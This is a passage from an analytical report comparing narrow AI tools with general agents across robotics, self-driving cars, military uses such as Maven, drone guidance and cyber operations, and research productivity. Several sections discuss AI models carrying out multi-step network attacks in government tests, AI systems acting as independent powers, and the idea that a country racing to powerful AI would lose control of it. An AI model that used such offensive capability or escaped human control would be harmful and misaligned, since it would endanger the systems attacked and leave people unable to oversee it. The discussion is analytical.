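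*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, directly tested whether broad training is better than building a narrow model from scratch, which none of the comparisons above shows. The researchers trained one group of models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, and another on a single task each. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each task, model and set of conditions. The people judging the trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot.

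Broadly trained models did better overall than single-task models after further training on each task. Without that extra training, they matched the single-task models in five of eight real-world comparisons and did worse in three. The researchers later found a data-processing error that may have hurt the performance of the models without extra training. They also made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so the differences between models are more informative than the success rates.

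The clearest benefit of broad training was that it required less data. At setting a breakfast table, a broadly trained model given 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task model given all of them. In simulation, broad training cut the demonstrations needed for the same performance by more than 70%. A general model is therefore a good starting point for a specialised robot, just as a large language model is for the smaller ones that companies distil from it.

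Success rates drop outside developers' own laboratories. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI agents on four kinds of robot. The main test was 5,699 head-to-head comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, and the systems got no extra training for the task. The general agents did about as well as the models built for robots, but all of them struggled to finish tasks reliably.

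In a second test, the researchers gave each robot model 100 demonstrations of each task. The models' rankings varied greatly from one kind of robot to another (agreement was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a good model for one arm may be a poor choice for another. On a humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five tasks, and the models' average progress ranged from 13% to 23%.

### Six failures an hour

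A 99% success rate would be excellent in these tests but could still be a nuisance in a warehouse. If a robot picks up 600 items an hour and each failure takes a worker two minutes to fix, the failures would take up 12 minutes of the worker's time every hour.

| Success rate | Failures | Robots that one worker can look after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 an hour | Half a robot |
| 99% | 6 an hour | 5 |
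| 99.9% | One every 1 hour 40 minutes | 50 |
| 99.99% | One every 16 hours 40 minutes | 500 |

At 90% reliability, two workers would have to follow each robot around, and they could probably do the picking faster themselves. Each improvement from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and so on, lets one worker look after ten times as many robots.

Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole job only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). So a robot that assembles boxes with 90% success may be very good at each step. It can recover from some errors by trying again, if it notices them. If two attempts each had an independent 99% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.99% of the time. But attempts are rarely independent, since a shiny packet that causes a camera error once will probably cause it again.

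High reliability also takes a long time to prove. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Fifty perfect trials rule out failure rates above roughly 6%. Showing 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 perfect trials, which a picking robot could complete in five hours, but a robot that needs ten minutes to assemble a box would need 500 hours.

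### When a less reliable robot is cheaper

A general robot can still be the better buy if it is much cheaper to move from one job to the next. If the two robots cost the same to buy and work at the same speed, the comparison is:

cost = set-up cost + items handled × failure rate × cost of each failure

Suppose a programmed cell costs $50,000 to set up for a new product and fails 0.1% of the time, while a general robot costs $1,000 to set up and fails 5% of the time. Each failure costs $1.

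| Items before the product changes | Programmed cell | General robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,010 | $1,500 |
| 100,000 | $50,100 | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 10,000,000 | $60,000 | $501,000 |

The general robot is cheaper for runs of fewer than a million items, which is about ten months' work at 600 items an hour, one shift a day. If each failure costs $10, perhaps because the robot drops a mug, break-even falls to 100,000 items, or about a month's work. A carmaker that welds the same body for years should program a dedicated robot cell. A firm that packs a different gift set every week might prefer the general robot, even though it fails 50 times as often.

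The $1,000 is optimistic for now. To improve at box assembly, the robots in *π*0.6* practised 1,920 times over two rounds. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so the practice could take as much as 320 hours of robot time, and people had to step in, reset the scene and label the results. General robots are also often slow, and most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. Toyota's results suggest that broad training will lower the set-up cost, but programmed cells are getting cheaper too. IFR says easier programming and integration are already cutting the cost of installing robots.

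### Driving, one job in an open world

Self-driving cars fall between the factory cell and the household robot. A passenger specifies little more than a destination, but on the way the car may encounter a fallen mattress or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Like translation, driving is a single task that requires broad knowledge.

The robotaxi company Waymo has published the best evidence that a system of this kind can be safe. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths.

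Serious crashes are rare, so the last figure depends on a small number of events. The study provides little evidence about deaths alone, because American drivers cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, careful driver would compare better. Even so, the reductions are large, and the study went through peer review.

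Waymo didn't need a general agent to get this far. It spent more than 15 years on driving alone, began in areas it had mapped in detail, and employs people who can advise a car remotely when its software is unsure. A car can also usually slow down or stop in that situation, while a robot carrying a full pan of soup has fewer safe options.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that current methods will give robots human dexterity. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He cites an experiment in which a person whose fingertips had been numbed took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Developers have huge collections of text, speech and images to train on, but nothing comparable for touch, and videos of people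 at work don't record what their fingers feel.

Developers can point out that the robots Ai and colleagues tested already fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso with simple two-fingered grippers. The model receives camera images and joint positions but no touch readings. These inputs may indicate some contact indirectly, such as when cloth bunches up or a joint stops short of its target. If that isn't enough, developers can add touch sensors and collect the missing data as the robots work.

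The reply shows that more household work is possible without touch than one might expect. However, a camera captures most of what matters when a robot folds a shirt, but much less when someone fastens a button behind their neck or feels for a loose wire inside a wall. Brooks's objection is strongest for tasks like these last two. The humanoid's failures in *RoboColosseum* don't show whether he is right, because it too had simple grippers and also had to control a walking body.

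### Which work is open to which robot

| Kind of work | Example | Robot that suits it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object in the same place | Welding car bodies | Programmed cell | Millions of robots in use |
| One job with varied objects | Picking parcels from a bin | Learned model for that job | Commercial use in warehouses |
| One job in an open world | Driving | Specialised system with broad knowledge | Good safety record in several cities |
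| A few jobs in a prepared place | Folding a hotel's laundry | General model tuned for each job | About 90% success on most jobs in one developer's tests |
| Any chore in a strange place | Tidying someone else's kitchen | General model that can plan | 60% to 80% on new tasks in one developer's tests, unreliable elsewhere |
| Fine work by touch | Rewiring an old house | None yet | Little |

No one has measured how much physical work falls into each of these rows. A reasonable guess is that the first three cover most of what factories, warehouses and transport firms want to automate, but only a small part of housework, construction, repairs and personal care. If so, narrow robots could make and move most goods, while people would still do most of the physical work in homes and hospitals.

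A narrow-only policy that limited what robots are *used* for would leave the first four rows legal, including a laundry robot whose software started out as Gemma. A rule against training new general models would not affect the programmed cells but could slow progress in the fourth row, where broad training is most useful. The household robot is harder to classify because it accepts almost any instruction and plans its own steps, but each chore may last only five minutes. A law against general agents would need to set the task length at which a robot counts as one.

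## Does military advantage come from specialised AI or from general agents?

Most documented battlefield gains have come from specialised AI, while general agents matter most in hacking. General assistants are spreading quickly through military offices, but there is little public evidence of how much they help.

Military value also differs from AI's other benefits because much of it is relative. A cancer drug works just as well if a rival country has it too, but a faster way to find tanks gives an army much less advantage once its enemy has it. A narrow-only policy might therefore reduce each major power's security only slightly if it bound them all, but it could greatly weaken a country that adopted it alone.

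| Function | What the AI does | Main kind of AI in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and target recognition | Finds vehicles or buildings in images | Narrow tools |
| Guidance | Steers a drone or missile to its target | Narrow tools |
| Air combat | Flies one aircraft against another | Narrow tools, mostly in tests |
| Logistics | Tracks people, equipment and supplies | Narrow tools and some assistants |
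| Planning | Matches weapons to targets and drafts orders | Narrow tools and general assistants |
| Intelligence analysis | Summarises and compares reports | General assistants |
| Cyber operations | Finds flaws in software, to use or repair them | Increasingly general agents |

### How Maven finds targets

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The first software only labelled objects in the video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested. The software company Palantir turned the project into a much larger platform, the Maven Smart System.

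Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how Maven works. It collects data from more than 150 sources, such as satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures outline possible targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another tool suggests which weapon to use against each target. Palantir says people still choose and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

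*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. Tom's Hardware reports that about 20 people there matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. The corps also hoped that Maven would help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, but Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* makes clear that this was a goal, not a result. In March 2026 the head of the agency then overseeing Maven said that it could generate 1,000 targeting *recommendations* an hour. If 20 people divided these among themselves to check, they could spend 72 seconds on each.

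Speed is useful only if the recommendations are good. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The models may have improved since, but nobody has published newer figures.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Some of that increase must be due to the number of aircraft and missiles available and to planning done before the war. A count of strikes also doesn't show how many hit the right target.

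Maven has grown beyond a single narrow tool. The Pentagon's AI chief said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and it also contains Claude, Anthropic's general model. Maven is therefore a large working example of the composite systems that Aguirre's Tool AI allows, although he would want much stronger guarantees of control than the Pentagon has made public.

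### Drones and fighter jets

In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies an attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and a small model on the drone then follows the object from one image to the next and steers towards it.

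Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to about 1.3. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and crews may save the autonomous drones for easier targets. But even half that improvement would be valuable to an army that uses drones by the million.

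A general model would add almost nothing to this task. The drone has to react many times a second, on a cheap chip, with no connection to a data centre. Deciding which vehicle is worth attacking takes broader knowledge, but the pilot has already made that choice.

Air combat is a harder test of narrow AI. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would not have. DARPA and the US Air Force then put similar programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of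 each other. The safety pilots on board the X-62A didn't have to take over during the dogfights.

DARPA hasn't said which side won. The tests show that a narrow program can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft without breaking the safety rules, but not that it fights better than a person. Modern fighters mostly attack with missiles from long range, so close manoeuvring is only part of a pilot's job. A pilot also has to decide whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile, which may depend on anything from an airline timetable to a ceasefire.

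### Language models in military offices

Armed forces have adopted general assistants much as large companies have. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to about 3 million staff. Google suggested using it for tasks such as summarising policy handbooks and drawing up checklists. These tasks would save time in any bureaucracy, and a ban on general agents would still allow them.

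Units also build their own software. DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has used Maven to create tools that combine its personnel and equipment records. The division must be able to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours, and the battalion's leaders say the tools make that easier. They haven't published a measurement, but readiness depends heavily on this sort of work.

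Language models have also moved closer to combat. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Outsiders can't tell how much of this Claude did and how much came from Maven's older, specialised models.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Relying on a general model can therefore make an army vulnerable, because losing one supplier may disrupt dozens of functions. Suppliers of narrow tools can also withdraw, as Google did from Maven, but losing one affects fewer functions.

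### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest case for the view that narrow tools are enough. To attack a network, a hacker has to explore unfamiliar machines, write programs, interpret the results and change plans when something fails. The designers of a narrow tool couldn't list all of these steps in advance.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) found that Anthropic's model was significantly better than earlier ones at attacks with many steps. A newer version then completed both of AISI's simulations, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI also tracks how long a skilled person would take to do the cyber tasks that models can complete. It estimates that this time doubles at close to the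 rate for software tasks in general, which is every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in a year.

The simulated networks were much easier to attack than a well-run military one. They were small, and each test began with the attacker already inside. AISI says they also had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The lack of a penalty matters a lot because it lets the attacker keep trying. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but on a defended network the first failure might alert someone.

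Specialised defences such as spam filters, antivirus programs and software that monitors for unusual traffic have long been in use. Each checks for a limited set of signs and runs continuously at low cost. They will probably stop many unsophisticated attacks, whether a person or an AI launches them, but they are weaker against an agent that can keep trying new methods.

The best newer defences contain general models. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems searched for flaws in widely used software and wrote repairs. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws. Each system did only this job, but combined older testing software with general language models. AISI has also tried frontier models on its own cloud systems. In two weeks, its staff and the models found several real problems, which AISI then fixed. Neither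 exercise included a narrow system without a general model, so they don't show how well one would have done.

Finding flaws faster may still not be enough for defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a national security strategy for AI by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran a company that supplied AI services to the Pentagon. It argues that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems because operators often take years to install repairs. Some of the machines have to run without interruption, and some use software whose maker has gone out of business.

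If a power company has 200 machines and each independently has a 1% chance of lacking an important repair, there is an 87% chance that at least one is exposed. Reducing each machine's chance to 0.1% lowers this to 18%. Even if an AI system can write a repair in minutes, the machine stays exposed until somebody installs it.

A rule against general agents could leave defenders worse off if it bound only them. Criminals and hostile states could keep using models that developers have released for anyone to download. In 2025, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones. It found a smaller gap in more recent tests, but that result does not reflect the latest jump in the leading models.

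A developer could build an agent that only hacks. Its domain would be narrow, yet it might act alone for days and do enormous damage. A policy that limits only generality would therefore permit one of the most dangerous systems in cyber operations, but limiting autonomy would take useful agents away from defenders.

### A decisive weapon

The military case for AGI depends mostly on weapons that don't exist yet. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of "superweapon". The first would let a country dominate its rivals without overcoming their nuclear weapons, perhaps through a cyberattack that disabled all their infrastructure at once. The second would also overcome the nuclear weapons, by revealing every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile. They see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention.

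Some items on their list might not need a general system. Finding submarines means picking out a faint signal in a great deal of sensor data, which narrow tools often do well. If a narrow tool could find them reliably, a narrow-only policy would not prevent the most destabilising result. A general system would be more useful for inventing the sensor or thinking of a new method.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that even if superintelligence designed a missile defence, the speed of building it could depend on a country's existing industry. Manufacturing capacity would then limit the benefit, as clinical trials do in medicine. Cyberweapons are the exception because software needs no factory and copies cost almost nothing, so a sudden advantage from general agents seems most plausible there.

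*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is Senate testimony based on a paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the Pentagon. Mitre asks what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers, "at the touch of a button". The first of his five problems is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim couldn't respond with a cyberattack of its own, though it might still have missiles.

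Mitre's second problem is a broad shift in the balance of power as armies adopt AGI. The last three are amateurs learning to make dangerous weapons, AI systems acting as independent powers, and instability caused by the race for AGI. Only the first two describe an advantage a country might win, so his list gives a government reasons to prepare for AGI but isn't a case for building it first.

None of the cases above tests the claim about superweapons directly. Maven, guided drones and the X-62A improved existing ways of fighting. The simulated cyberattacks come closest, but taking over a small, undefended network is very far from disabling a country.

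### Inventing and adopting

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) examines how electricity, a general-purpose technology, changed armed forces. The change took decades and affected communications, transport and factories as well as weapons. The countries that gained most had many civilian electrical engineers and electrical companies.

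Russia pioneered some military uses of electricity, including electric mines, but couldn't equip and train a whole army. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could learn Russian marching orders from poorly protected messages, and they captured 100,000 men.

Ding and Dafoe considered whether Russia was simply poor or badly organised by looking at submarines, a narrower technology that spread at about the same time. Russia did much better with submarines. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 in total. The comparison supports their theory, though the two fleets had different missions and the main evidence is still one technology in two countries.

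On this theory, AI would do more for communications, intelligence and logistics than for weapons, and its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview by the student Kevin Wang (2025), Ding said that past leaders were the countries that spread such technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the best inventions.

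Maven fits this fairly well. More than 100,000 people used it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is rapid growth, but after nine years it is only about 3% of the Pentagon's staff. Ukraine fits less well, because its army spread guided drones through its forces within a few years even though Ukraine's economy is much smaller than Russia's. However, Ukraine has many software engineers, whom Ding would count as part of its industrial base, and a war for survival speeds up adoption.

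Ding's argument also doesn't favour narrow tools over general ones. Either kind has to spread through an army, and a general assistant that needs no special training could spread faster than 50 separate tools. If agents could rewrite old software and train staff, adoption might take years instead of decades. Ding and Dafoe allow for something like this when they note that autonomy is one way AI differs from electricity.

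### Racing and sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend a race to superintelligence. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that seems close to winning the race, first by stealing information and corrupting the software, and in the worst case by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a country that gave up general agents would lose less than it might fear, because its rivals would not have let it gain a decisive lead.

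RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game and reaches a more pessimistic version of the same result. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both economies grow by 3% if neither country sabotages the other and by 1% if both do. If only one does, its economy grows by 4% and the other doesn't grow. Sabotage gains each country one percentage point whatever the other does, so both choose it and grow by 1% instead of 3%. Adding wonder weapons or the chance of a first strike to the RAND model makes the rivalry more dangerous.

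*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that countries shouldn't race but doubts that sabotage would hold AI back for good. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, only missiles could stop those projects, and threatening to fire them at a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

Aguirre goes further in Keep The Future Human, arguing that very powerful AI would "absorb, rather than bestow, power", so the country that won a race to build it would only be the first to lose control. He would rather have the US government pay for a large programme to build secure chips and rewrite existing software so that mathematical proofs could guarantee its security.

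The documented cases support part of this. Drone guidance and image recognition gave armies real advantages without AGI, and secure software would help against human hackers as well as AI. But AI tools would do much of the rewriting needed to secure software, and the best tools for that are currently general models. His larger claim depends on whether people could control AGI. No country would win a race to build AGI that nobody could control, but if one country could control it, a rival that had stopped at narrow tools might be in serious trouble, particularly in cyber operations.

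### What secrecy hides

Most of the public evidence comes from officials who want funding and companies that want contracts, and neither group has much reason to announce a failure. Reports even disagree about how many people use Maven. Tom's Hardware reported that it had just over 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 then. But Newsmax reports that Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. The two sources may have counted users differently.

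The public doesn't know how often Maven's recommendations are wrong, how often people reject them, or how many of the strikes on Iran killed civilians because of a software error. Governments say even less about their own cyberattacks. An agency might already have a better narrow hacking tool than anything in AISI's tests, or it might have tried to build one and failed. Much less is publicly known about China's systems than about America's, so comparisons between the two countries are largely guesses.

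Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to agree on a narrow-only policy. A country that stopped at specialised tools would want proof that the other side had stopped too, but the same data centre could run a target-recognition model one day and a general agent the next. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without a way to check compliance would be useless. They suggest that AI inspectors might eventually examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, although they call the idea speculative.

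## Would most of AI's value come from research or from ordinary work?

The leaders of the largest AI companies mostly promise discoveries. Demis Hassabis talks about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman expects that AI's effect on science may "surpass everything else". If most of the value does lie in discoveries, specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold might deliver a good deal of it, although Dario Amodei's forecast for biology relies on general agents. Narrow tools may miss much more if most of the value lies in the work of accountants, shop assistants and nurses, because those jobs consist of many small tasks that differ from one workplace to the next.

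### The case for ordinary work

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the company leaders are wrong about where most of AI's value will come from. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* starts with American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and buildings. Total factor productivity contributed 0.8 percentage points.

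In official statistics, research paid for by private firms accounts for about 0.2 of those 0.8 points. For public research, the essay uses an early estimate from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) of a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points. Fieldhouse and Mertens later lowered the estimate to a fifth, which hardly changes the total. Research therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points. Much of the rest came from things like better management, practice, and firms copying one another.

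Erdil and Barnett then compare how strongly output responds to labour and to research. An elasticity of 0.6 means that 1% more of something raises output by about 0.6%. That is roughly the figure for labour in the United States, and they think the figure for research is about a fifth as large, or 0.12. They also consider a higher figure of 0.3, which follows from assuming that research causes *all* growth in total factor productivity. If the elasticities stayed the same however much of each input the economy had, the effects would be:

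| What increases | Extra output from doubling it | Extra output from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Labour (0.6) | 52% | 298% |
| Research (0.12) | 9% | 32% |
| Research, higher figure (0.3) | 23% | 100% |

The comparison favours ordinary work partly because there is so much more of it. By the essay's figures, America spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. If artificial workers added 1% to the whole workforce and were spread across the economy, they would raise output by about 0.6%. If they all did research instead, they would increase the research workforce by about 20%, and output would eventually rise by about 2.2%, even at the lower elasticity. The gain from research would be smaller unless laboratories and equipment grew too. Still, research looks like the better use of artificial workers while they are scarce, and ordinary work becomes the better use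 only when there are enough of them to do a large share of all jobs.

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI companies will earn more by selling AI for ordinary work than for research, because a firm that does research captures only part of the benefit. That is a good prediction about where companies will deploy their AI systems, but it doesn't show that society benefits most from them there. A government could also pay for research that firms won't.

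### What medical scientists do all day

Research would still provide most of AI's value if AI could take it over long before it could do other jobs. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it could, because a scientist does much more than think. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists do from a database of occupations and guessed which ones AI could do using only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics.

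| Abstract reasoning is enough (6) | The task needs something more (8) |
|---|---|
| Standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Handling toxic materials safely |
| Teaching doctors and technicians | Evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms |
| Writing journal articles | Planning and directing studies |
| Applying for grants | Preparing and analysing tissue samples |
| Helping to develop public health standards | Developing methods and instruments |
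| Advising doctors and other researchers | Studying health and how bodies work |
| | Investigating the causes and spread of disease |
| | Using equipment such as electron microscopes |

Only one of the five most important tasks is in the left-hand column. Nobody knows how the scientist's time really divides among the 14 tasks. If each took the same amount of time and AI made the six in that column instant, the other eight would remain, and the scientist would finish the work only 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75 times as fast. Weighting the tasks by the database's importance ratings instead gives a speed-up of 1.67, so the result doesn't depend much on treating them equally.

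Amdahl's law applies here too, so the last few tasks matter most. Making ten of the 14 tasks instant would speed up the job 3.5 times, while making 13 instant would speed it up 14 times. To get that far, an AI system would have to use a computer, manage long projects, work with colleagues and handle physical objects. Erdil and Barnett argue that a system with all those abilities could do most other jobs, and that a large part of the ordinary workforce would therefore be automated before research was.

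Some of the labels are now out of date. Planning studies, developing methods and investigating diseases require persistence and judgement more than physical work, and Claude's search for new enzymes included some of this work. If general agents could do those three tasks as well, the speed-up would be 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8. A medical scientist would then lose a fair amount under a ban on agents, but the five hands-on tasks would still limit what agents could add.

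The table also doesn't cleanly separate work for narrow tools from work for general ones. Teaching, writing and advising suit a general assistant. Narrow tools are often more useful in the right-hand column, where software can read a tissue sample or predict that a molecule will be toxic. Measuring only the time saved misses part of their benefit, because a scientist who picks a better drug target may get a better result from the same hours of work.

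### Do the growth figures undercount research?

The 0.2 points for private research count only the benefits that spill over to other firms, for example when one drugmaker learns from a competitor's product. They leave out what the original investor gains (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*). The Bureau's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) cites an estimate that these direct gains added about 0.2 points a year to economic growth between 1987 and 2007. That estimate is rough and covers a different period, but adding it brings research's contribution to about 0.6 points.

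A further problem, according to the note, is that when a factory buys a better machine, growth accounts credit the gain to investment and not to the research behind the machine. In the standard textbook model, better technology makes investment more profitable, so firms keep investing until output per hour has risen by the original gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.6, a direct contribution of 0.6 points becomes a full point.

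| What research gets credit for | Points a year | Share of the 1.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count | 0.4 | 21% |
| Plus direct gains to the firms that paid for it | 0.6 | 32% |
| Plus the investment that follows | 1.0 | 53% |

The bottom row is a textbook calculation, not a measurement. Even so, the range is wide enough that "a fifth" isn't a settled figure. American accounts also omit what American research does for other countries, which De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) have tried to estimate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*.

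Erdil and Barnett anticipated part of this objection, replying that productivity varies between places and periods for many reasons besides research, and that labour would still have twice the elasticity of research even if research got credit for all growth in total factor productivity. Their reply supports their conclusion about a world where AI can do nearly every job, but it is less useful for judging the nearer future, when better tools for scientists might be worth a lot relative to their cost. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140% to 210% on the American government's non-defence research, which suggests that the country does far too little of it.

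### What a cure is worth

Critics of the essay also object that output is the wrong measure. Cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year, and many of them have retired, so a cure might add little to output. But American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that rate, preventing all these deaths would be worth over $6 trillion a year, about a fifth of the American economy. The true figure would be lower, because some of those saved would soon die of something else. For comparison, raising output by a fifth through ordinary work would take about 36% more labour, at an elasticity of 0.6.

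The essay's main claim is about output, and it could be true even if health matters more. But Erdil and Barnett also expect ordinary automation to be the main cause of faster *medical* progress, since research depends on people who build and supply laboratories. They have a point, because a clinical trial, the slowest part of developing a drug, consists largely of ordinary work such as recruiting patients, taking blood and keeping records. More workers can't shorten the wait to see whether a patient relapses, though, and more nursing or record-keeping wouldn't cure a disease for which nobody has found a drug.

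If health accounts for most of AI's value, narrow tools look more valuable than they do in the growth figures, but only to the extent that they can get new treatments through trials.

### Can AI research feed on itself?

Research on AI could be an exception to the historical pattern. If AI systems found better algorithms, the same chips could run more or better artificial researchers, who would find better algorithms still. Erdil and Barnett thought this loop might have roughly even odds of taking off if research depended only on researchers' effort. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. In American manufacturing, labour and capital have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. If thinking and experiments had the same elasticity in AI research, and both mattered equally, unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of chips would produce only about five times as much research.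 Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI.

Critics expected AI research to be automated early anyway, because AI researchers are expensive, few regulations restrict their work, they can test an idea cheaply and discard it if it fails, and AI companies know this job better than any other. Events since 2025 partly support the critics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. On a standard test of making AI training code run faster, the model's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

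Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. These are also a company's reports about its own product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code now limits the company's pace.

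Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In the past, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms seem to have grown at about the same rate, and each 1% gain in efficiency has added about 0.065 points. One extra point of capability therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15% to produce the next point:

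15% more research → 15% better algorithms → 15 × 0.065 ≈ 1 more point

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's researchers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points over the relevant period, so that works out at 9% a point. To meet the 15% threshold, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. At 9%, each gain leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades. But Cunningham and colleagues think the percentage is rising. Two of them work at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. In a summary for METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

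An acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. The same model separates the skills that improve algorithms from the skills that other employers want, and the loop can continue if only the algorithm-improving skills grow. Progress could then be very fast in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and slow in hospitals and on building sites. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how even the research gains could run out. It compares AI agents to robots that have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

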